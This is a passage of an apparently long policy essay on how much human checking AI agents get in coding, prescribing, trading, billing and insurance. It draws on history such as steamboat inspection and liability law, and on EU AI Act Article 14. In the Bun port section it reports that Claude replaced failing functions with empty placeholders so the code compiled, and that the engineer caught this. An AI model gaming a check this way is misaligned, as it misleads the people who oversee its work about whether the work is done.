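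The finished change added just over a million lines. At 500 lines an hour, a person would need about 2,000 hours to read it, or about a working year. Sumner read a lot of the code but relied mainly on tests that Bun's developers had already written. These were in a third language, TypeScript, so the same tests could run on the old version and the new one. On one operating system, 60,624 tests made almost 1.4 million comparisons between what the program did and what it should have done. Two more copies of Claude reviewed each piece of code. They saw only the change, not the reasoning behind it, and were told to assume it was wrong.

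A person was still needed to check the work, even with the tests. At one stage, Sumner asked for code that would compile into a program that could run. Claude replaced some of the functions that caused errors with empty placeholders, so the code compiled but those functions were useless. Sumner noticed and changed the reviewers' instructions to prevent such workarounds. Before accepting the port, Sumner also confirmed that the tests were running and that nobody had deleted or skipped any.

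The port still introduced 19 faults that the team knew of, and the team had fixed them all by July. One came from an instruction that ran in the developers' version of the program but was missing from the version that users got. But the new release also fixed 128 bugs from the last Zig version.

Anthropic owns Bun and makes Claude, so Sumner had an interest in a good result. But Claude Code has run on the new version since June, which Willison confirmed by finding traces of the Rust code in his own copy. A serious fault would have been hard to hide from its many users.

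Checking the port added almost no cost because the developers had already spent years writing the tests it used. An insurer could build a similar set of tests from past claims whose correct outcomes experts have agreed on, but it would have to pay those experts before it knew how much the tests would save.

### Prescriptions in Utah

Utah lets companies test AI prescribing under agreements that temporarily relax state rules. Under the first agreement, Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions written by clinicians. A physician reviews the first 250 renewals in each drug class and about 10 percent after that, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. A renewal costs $4, compared with $39 for a video visit with one of the company's physicians, according to MedBound Times' *Utah Becomes First State to Launch AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*. The price difference is a rough guide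 to the labor saved, although a video visit can cover much more than a renewal.

In October 2026, another company, Nolla Health, began a one-year pilot in which AI issues new prescriptions for acne. Adults answer questions and scan their faces with a phone. The system then chooses from a list of approved creams and other topical treatments. It does not handle severe acne.

Physicians review less as the pilot grows. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it goes out. The system then issues prescriptions itself, and a physician reviews them afterwards each day, until the pilot reaches 500 patients. After that, a physician reviews a sample each week. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), which relies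 on the company's announcement, differs on some details. It reports that two physicians approve each early prescription, that later reviews happen at least weekly, and that the final sample is 10 percent a month plus every case that involves a side effect or that the system passes to a person.

To move to the next stage, the company needs 95 percent agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The company says clinicians already agreed with more than 96 percent of the system's recommendations in real cases, so the agreement target is not very demanding. The small number of patients also limits what the safety target can show. If none of 500 patients has a serious reaction, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6 percent, at 95 percent confidence. This may be enough for acne creams, which rarely cause serious harm, but it would be poor evidence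 for a blood thinner.

The price of the service makes it hard to keep reviewing every prescription. Nolla charges from $4.99 a month. If a physician's time costs $120 an hour and a review takes three minutes, each review costs $6, more than the first month's fee. Reviewing only 10 percent of prescriptions would bring the average cost down to 60 cents per prescription. The company would therefore have a reason to reduce review even if the early results were only fairly good, so it matters that the state has to approve each step.

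Sampling also protects patients less than one might expect from the percentage. Suppose the system issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and five are wrong. A random 10 percent sample would miss all five in about 59 percent of months. Reviewers can eventually use the samples to estimate how often the system makes mistakes, but most patients who get a wrong prescription will have to notice the problem themselves. Acne patients often can, and they can message a physician through the app at no extra cost.

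Early evidence from the renewal pilot is encouraging. According to a summary by the State of Utah, clinicians agreed with the AI's recommendations as often as they agreed with each other, and the system tended to be too cautious. The pilot also dropped one drug from its list, which suggests that the reviews can change what the system is allowed to do. By contrast, Robodebt grew to 20,000 notices a week without a similar requirement to show that the notices were right.

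### Trading, sales and billing

There are fewer published cases for the other work that agents are taking on. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that two kinds of automated work had at least doubled their share of use between November 2025 and February 2026 among customers who build Claude into their own software. One was sales work, such as researching potential customers and drafting emails to them. The other was trading and market operations, including monitoring markets, proposing specific investments and telling traders about market conditions.

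The share has doubled, even though automated use as a whole fell sharply in this part of Anthropic's data, but it may still be small. An agent that proposes an investment may also leave the trade to a person. The finding is therefore good evidence that firms want to automate this work, but weak evidence that they have stopped supervising it.

Sales and trading grew at a similar pace but seem to carry very different risks. A bad sales email usually wastes a few seconds of the recipient's time. If it contains a false promise, the customer will probably find out and complain. A bad trading decision can lose a lot of money and still be hard to recognize. A strategy that loses 5 percent a year on average, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, will still make a profit in about 37 percent of years if its returns follow a normal distribution. Although the firm sees the agent's results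 every day, it may need years of them to tell whether the agent's judgment is good.

Checking the reasoning behind a trade takes less time than waiting for results, but an analyst may have to repeat most of the research. A firm that trades with its own money has a strong reason to pay for this check. A firm that manages other people's savings has less reason to, because it bears less of the loss, although it may lose clients.

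Automated support for payment and billing problems is already common among the same Anthropic customers. Customer service workers earn much less than traders, but companies employ so many of them that the wage bill is large. Most billing errors involve small sums, and customers can often spot the errors on their next bill. The main risk is that a customer who complains reaches the same agent that made the mistake.

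### Five kinds of work compared

Entries marked "est." are rough estimates rather than published figures.

| | Benefit and insurance decisions | Market monitoring and trading | Routine prescribing | Customer billing support | Software changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Wage bill** | About $27 billion a year for US claims adjusters, from O*NET data | Large (est.) | Moderate (est.) | Large (est.) | Very large (est.) |
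| **Labor cost share** | High (est.) | Moderate, because data and computing also cost money (est.) | High (est.) | High (est.) | High (est.) |
| **Available tools** | Automated notices on a large scale by 2016, according to LSJ | Share of use at least doubled in three months, according to Anthropic | Limited to pilots in Utah, according to ASCO AI in Oncology | Already common, according to Anthropic | A 535,496-line port in 11 days, according to Sumner |
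| **Relative cost of a check** | 2: close to deciding again (est.) | 2: close to repeating the research (est.) | 1: a physician reviews the images and answers (est.) | 1: a supervisor rereads the exchange (est.) | 0: existing tests do most of it, according to Sumner |
| **Feedback delay** | 2: Robodebt lasted until 2019, according to Community Legal Centres Australia | 1: quick results that take much longer to interpret (est.) | 1: weeks (est.) | 1: the next bill (est.) | 0: hours or days for faults that tests catch, according to Sumner |
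| **Who bears an error** | 2: claimants, including the 381,000 people counted by AAP | 1: the firm and its clients (est.) | 1: the patient, but the company may not disclaim liability, under its agreement with Utah | 1: the customer, who can complain (est.) | 1: the developer and its users (est.) |
| **Score** | **6** | **4** | **3** | **3** | **1** |

The entry on liability for prescribing comes from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026). Prescribing and billing tie, but prescribing ranks higher because a refund can undo a billing error but not an injury caused by a prescribing error.

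Benefit and insurance decisions would still rank first if any one of their scores fell by a point. The rest of the ranking is much less certain, because only one point separates trading from prescribing and billing, and every checking score for trading is an estimate.

Software would move the furthest, from a score of 1 to 4, level with trading. Without good tests, somebody has to read the code, which could easily take more than half as long as writing it, and faults might take months to appear. A company that has used agents safely on well-tested code should therefore not assume they will be as safe on an old payroll program with no tests.

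The scores for trading and prescribing depend on how firms use the agents. A trading firm that risks only its own money would score 3, while one that invests the pensions of people who can't easily move them would score 5. Prescribing would rise from 3 to 4 if the pilots expanded to drugs whose harm takes years to appear.

An insurer could lower its score by changing which decisions an agent may make. Suppose the agent can approve claims but must pass every possible refusal to a person who has no target to meet. A wrong approval then costs the insurer rather than the claimant, which lowers the score by two points. The insurer can also find overpayments in its records within months, which removes another point and brings the score from 6 to 3. If a tenth of claims go to a person and each of those takes twice as long as the average claim, the insurer still saves about 80 percent of the labor,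 before paying for the agent or any other checks.

### Why labor cost is a poor guide to danger

All five kinds of work pass the screen, so labor costs explain why employers want to automate them but not which is most dangerous. At the two ends of the table, the better-paid work is the less dangerous. Bun's engineers work for Anthropic, whose staff cost an average of about 16 times as much an hour, including stock, as the median US claims adjuster earns. Yet the engineers' work was much easier to check, because a test costs the same to run however much the programmer being replaced is paid.

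Decisions made in low-paid jobs can do a lot of harm if each one is too small to be worth contesting. The people from whom Robodebt wrongly recovered money lost an average of just under $2,000 each, which would pay for less than seven hours of a lawyer's time at $300 an hour. The later class action added little incentive to fight, since more than half of the people it compensated got less than $300 each, on top of refunds or canceled debts. The combined loss of $750 million would have justified a lot of checking, but no single claimant had a reason to pay for it.

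An AI system also looks more accurate than it is when people do not contest its wrong decisions. If an agent wrongly refuses 1,000 insurance claims and only 20 people appeal, the insurer learns of 20 errors and might cut its review staff because complaints are rare. The people least likely to appeal may be those who are ill, short of money or unsure of their rights, so the hidden errors could also be the most harmful.

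An employer that assigned its reviewers according to pay would probably send them to the software team first. The reviewers might do more good by auditing a random sample of refused claims, including those that nobody appealed. If they examined 300 refusals and found no mistakes, the employer could be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 in 100 refusals was wrong. At one hour per refusal and $50 an hour, the audit would cost $15,000.

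## Inspection, liability and legal duties to oversee

An insurer could easily afford to audit 300 refused claims, but every mistake it found would mean another claim to pay. When errors mostly harm other people, an employer needs an outside reason to pay for checking. Courts can make it compensate the people it harms, liability insurers can charge careless employers higher premiums, and governments can require human review or send inspectors. Britain and the United States tried most of these measures on factories and steamboats in the nineteenth century, but serious inspection began decades after the machines came into use.

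### Four inspectors for 4,000 mills

Richard Arkwright opened his water-powered cotton mill at Cromford, England, in 1771. Parliament restricted child labor in mills in 1802 and 1819, but neither law provided for adequate inspection, according to The Peel Web, a history site. Age limits were also hard to enforce because England had no birth certificates until after 1836.

The Factory Act of 1833 created the first government factory inspectors. It banned most textile mills from employing children under nine and limited those aged 9 to 13 to 48 hours a week. Inspectors could enter a mill whenever it was running and make binding rules, according to the text of the act on The Victorian Web. Manufacturers had suggested appointing inspectors, according to The Peel Web, perhaps because owners who obeyed the law were losing business to competitors who broke it.

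Four inspectors were responsible for about 4,000 mills, and the UK Parliament concludes that owners widely evaded the act. An inspector who visited one mill every working day would have needed more than three years to visit all 1,000 of his mills.

The inspectors also had poor incentives. *Corruption and the Public Service Ethos in Mid-Victorian Administration* (Cawood, 2020) reports that they earned £1,000 a year but at first had to pay their own travel and lodging, so every extra visit cost them money. They routinely stayed and dined with the mill owners they inspected. By December 1836 Leonard Horner, the best known of the four, had five deputies. One of them was slow to hand over the fines he collected, and another seems to have kept some.

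The evidence that violations fell is thin. *Factory Acts*, a page on a university wiki, reports that the number of children in textile factories fell from 56,000 to 33,000 in the following years. But the act also required employers to provide schooling for younger children, which made these children more expensive to hire. Mills could have employed fewer children while still overworking the ones they kept. Parliament did not extend the rules to other industries until 1867, according to The National Archives' *1833 Factory Act*.

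### Steamboat boilers

Robert Fulton began a commercial steamboat service in New York in 1807. Steamboat boilers often burst. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) cites an estimate that explosions killed about 3,270 people in the United States between 1816 and 1848.

Congress passed its first steamboat safety law in 1838. *Administration and "The Democracy"* (Mashaw, 2008) explains why it failed. A boat owner asked a federal judge to appoint an inspector, then paid the inspector $5 to certify the hull and $5 for the boilers. The law did not set the number of inspectors or define a sound boiler. Inspectors competed for the fees, and boats passed through many districts, so owners could choose the most lenient inspector.

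The law relied mainly on lawsuits and punishment. Courts had to presume that an explosion resulted from negligence, and they could convict a careless captain or engineer of manslaughter if someone died. But prosecutors brought only 18 cases in the first ten years. Nine led to convictions, and six of the people convicted had their penalties reduced or canceled.

In 1852 the U.S. Congress set up a professional inspection service for passenger steamers. Nine supervising inspectors oversaw local boards, each with one inspector for hulls and one for boilers. The inspectors received salaries, and the fees from boat owners went to the Treasury. They tested boilers by filling them with water at 1.5 times the permitted working pressure. They also licensed engineers and pilots, and they could inspect a boat without notice. Once a board had refused a boat a certificate, no other board could inspect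 it until the owner had fixed the defects, which made it harder to shop for a lenient board.

Early enforcement was not strict everywhere. Scientific American's *Steamboat Inspectors* complained that the New York inspectors were too easy on owners. But in 1856 the service inspected 1,122 steamers, or about 125 for each supervising inspector. Local inspectors did most of that work.

Inspectors reported 315 deaths on the western rivers in the five years after the law, compared with 1,571 in the five years before. Mashaw warns that the earlier figure came from newspapers, which in the late 1850s reported nearly twice as many deaths as the inspectors did. Even with the earlier figure halved, deaths fell by about 60 percent while traffic grew.

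Langlois and colleagues account for traffic by counting explosions per million person-miles, where a person-mile is one passenger or crew member traveling one mile. They fit this equation to figures for 1825 to 1860:

log of explosion rate = constant + effects of time, boat age and crowding + effect of the 1852 law

The law's estimated effect is −1.049, which means that the explosion rate was about 65 percent lower (1 − *e*^−1.049) than it would otherwise have been. The 1838 law had no measurable effect.

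The estimate uses only 36 yearly figures, and new equipment may explain some of the improvement. For example, a pump that kept water flowing to the boilers while a boat was docked came into wide use just before 1852. But the researchers found no significant effect when they repeated the analysis as if the law had begun in 1848 or 1850, which makes it more likely that the law itself mattered.

| | British textile mills | US passenger steamboats |
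|---|---|---|
| Early commercial use | 1771 | 1807 |
| First national law | 1802 | 1838 |
| Salaried government inspectors | 1833 | 1852 |
| **Years from use to salaried inspectors** | 62 | 45 |
| **Sites per inspector** | About 1,000 mills | About 125 steamers per supervising inspector, with local inspectors to help |
| **Evidence of improvement** | Fewer child workers, but widespread evasion | About 65 percent fewer explosions than expected without the law |

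Counting the delay in years understates it, because people used the machines more and more in the meantime. Travel on the western rivers grew about fortyfold between 1825 and 1852.

### Liability

Liability makes a firm count some of the harm that its errors do to other people. The firm then checks an agent's work when

cost of a check < error rate × (firm's own loss + chance of paying × compensation)

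If a firm had to compensate every victim in full, it would have as much reason to check for errors as society does. But many victims never learn of the error or can't afford to sue. If only 20 in every 1,000 victims collect full compensation, the firm pays for 2 percent of the harm. Courts would have to award each of those 20 victims 50 times their loss to restore the full incentive.

A firm also can't pay more than it owns, so liability gives a company with $1 million in assets no more reason to prevent a $10 million disaster than a $1 million one. Langlois and colleagues say few people sued under the 1838 law partly because many steamboat owners had little money to pay damages.

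Harsher liability may even leave the work to less careful firms, since owners with little to lose have less reason to quit. In 1848 the US patent commissioner reported complaints that the presumption of negligence had driven many responsible owners out of the steamboat business.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to software, including AI systems, put on the market after December 9, 2026. Victims will have to prove that a defect injured them, damaged their property or destroyed their data, but not that the manufacturer was negligent. The directive does not cover purely financial losses, so it would not help most people whose benefits an AI agent wrongly cut.

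### Insurance

Insurance turns an uncertain future loss into a yearly premium. If reviewing an agent's decisions costs $50,000 a year and lowers the firm's premium by $80,000, the firm will pay for the review even if it doesn't expect a lawsuit. Without a discount for checking, insurance gives the firm less reason to check, because the insurer pays for the firm's errors.

To set the discount, an insurer needs to know how much checking reduces losses, but a new technology has few records. By 1842 US insurers had stopped covering steamboat losses from boiler explosions. Public inspection later gave them better information. In 1853 the supervising inspectors reported that insurers were far more willing to cover boats that had passed inspection, although the inspectors had an interest in saying so.

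Thousands of firms may use agents built on the same model, so one faulty update could lead to claims from all of them at once, whereas boilers usually burst one at a time. Insurance also covers only what a firm might have to pay, so it adds no reason to prevent harm for which victims can't get compensation.

Catalini and colleagues expect some companies to sell agents' work with a guarantee of the result, which they call "Liability-as-a-Service." Such a company would have a strong reason to check the work, but only for errors that its customers notice. An insurer that bought claims decisions this way might never complain about a wrongly refused claim.

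### Compulsory human review

A law that requires human review forces employers to pay for some checking, but it doesn't make checking more profitable, so they still have a reason to choose the cheapest kind that satisfies the law. If the law only requires a person to approve each decision, the cheapest option is to have someone sign off without examining it. A reviewer who has to approve 400 decisions in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each.

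More time does not help a reviewer who lacks authority, which was reportedly the problem at naviHealth. The steamboat inspectors of 1838 had the authority to refuse a certificate, but the owner could then pay the next $5 fee to a different inspector.

A law could instead require that reviewers have enough time and can disagree without penalty. These conditions are harder to verify than a signature. A regulator could test them by planting known errors in an agent's work and counting how many the reviewers catch. It could also compare how often different reviewers overrule the agent, although a low rate might just mean the agent makes few mistakes.

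### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The act classes many systems used for hiring, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits as high-risk.

The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The system must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. For some systems that identify people from biometric data such as their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses.

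Article 14 mainly concerns how developers design a system. Article 26 requires the organization that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Breaking these rules can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

Neither article sets a minimum time per decision or a share of errors that reviewers must catch. An employer could give reviewers full authority to overrule an agent but assign them so many cases that they rarely use it. Regulators and courts would then have to decide whether the oversight was "effective."

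The list of high-risk uses also has gaps. It includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but not decisions on private insurance claims. It covers AI systems that public authorities use to grant or reclaim benefits, but Robodebt would probably not count as AI because it used simple arithmetic.

The duties for the listed uses were due to begin on August 2, 2026. Six days earlier, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force and postponed them to December 2, 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, the new date is August 2, 2028.

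The 16-month delay for the listed uses is long compared with how quickly firms have adopted agents. Among some of Anthropic's business customers, the shares of use for automated sales and trading work at least doubled in three months. The share of Anthropic's own model research led by Claude rose from zero to 26 percent in six months. Employers could therefore reorganize a lot of work around agents before the duty to oversee them begins, and adding reviewers is usually harder once a process runs without them.

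However, the act does not list sales, trading or model research as high-risk. It does list hiring and benefit decisions, but there is much less evidence about how quickly agents are taking those over. The EU adopted Article 14 before agents were common, which is early by historical standards. US steamboat passengers waited 45 years for effective inspection.

### Public inspection

Inspectors give a firm a reason to check by threatening it with a penalty. If the firm considers only money, it obeys when

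yearly saving from not checking < yearly chance of getting caught × penalty

If a firm saves $300,000 a year by skipping review and inspectors have a 30 percent chance of catching it each year, the penalty must be more than $1 million to make skipping review unprofitable. That 30 percent is about the rate at which a factory inspector could have visited each mill. The penalty must be larger if inspectors are scarcer or easily fooled.

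Licensing can work with fewer prosecutions because a firm must show that its work is safe before it can operate. A steamer without a certificate could not legally carry passengers, so its owner risked losing the whole business rather than just paying an occasional fine. Utah's prescribing pilots work similarly, since a company needs the state's approval before it can reduce physician review. But an overworked or overcautious inspector can delay a useful service.

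Unlike factory inspectors, inspectors of AI agents could learn something about thousands of workplaces by testing one widely used agent. But the test would not show whether each employer gives its reviewers enough time or acts on what they find. Inspectors would still have to examine individual employers, and governments might again appoint far too few of them.

### Would markets supply enough checking?

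Catalini and colleagues expect firms to check too little if left alone, so they want liability rules that make firms pay for rare disasters. They also want governments to treat verification tools as public goods, along with reliable records that people can use to check an agent's work.

The history of steamboats supports their diagnosis better than it supports liability as the remedy. The 1838 law made it easier to sue over explosions but had no measurable effect on them, while inspection seems to have worked. The history also gives some support to public investment. In the 1830s the federal government paid for boiler experiments at the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia that disproved several popular theories about why boilers exploded.

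Langlois and colleagues suggest that this research may have done more for safety than the laws did, but they did not test that claim. The knowledge also spread slowly. The separate printing of the institute's report ran to only 500 copies, and a government report with long extracts from it, printed in 10,000 copies, did not appear until 1849.

Others expect customers, insurers and the fear of a bad reputation to discipline careless firms. Steamboats provide evidence for this view too. In the data from Langlois and colleagues, the average explosion rate fell by about 82 percent between 1825–1829 and 1848–1852, before effective inspection began. They attribute the decline to better machinery and management. They also suggest that owners had more reason to supervise their crews as fewer boats belonged to large groups of part owners.

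A burst boiler could wreck a steamboat and make the newspapers, so owners had strong reasons to prevent explosions. An insurer that wrongly refuses a claim, however, usually keeps the money, and few people hear about it. Market pressure is therefore likely to be much better at preventing software crashes that customers see than errors in benefit or insurance decisions.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect safety concerns to make buyers slower to adopt AI where errors have serious consequences. One of their examples is a sepsis prediction tool made by Epic, a medical records software company. The tool looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it. That failure gives buyers a good reason to be careful, but hospitals adopted the tool before they knew how badly it worked.

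Public inspection can make market pressure more effective. Mashaw reports that owners of steamers exempt from the 1852 law asked for inspections anyway, and that some companies refused to hire unlicensed engineers for their exempt boats. Certificates gave passengers, who could not judge a boiler themselves, a basis for choosing a boat.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue that the pace of AI's effects on society will depend more on human and organizational change than on AI's capabilities. They favor a broad set of defenses and call resilience the most neglected one. They also criticize people who treat existing professions and rules as fixed and expect technology to fit around them. By that reasoning, compulsory review could do harm if it mainly protects jobs that no longer make the work safer.

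Some organizations change quickly, though AT&T's slow switch to dial telephones fits the view that most do not. Human review of code fell sharply at one software company in a little over two years, and Robodebt was operating on a huge scale by the year after its launch. The few large organizations that move quickly can harm people even if the average organization is slow. Courts and regulators may also adapt more slowly than the firms they oversee.

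Resilience could still limit the damage from errors that get past every check. For health insurance, it might mean free appeals that take days instead of years, with the insurer paying for care until the decision. The insurer would then lose money when a patient contested a wrong refusal, so it would have a reason to check before refusing. Patients who never appeal would still get no benefit.
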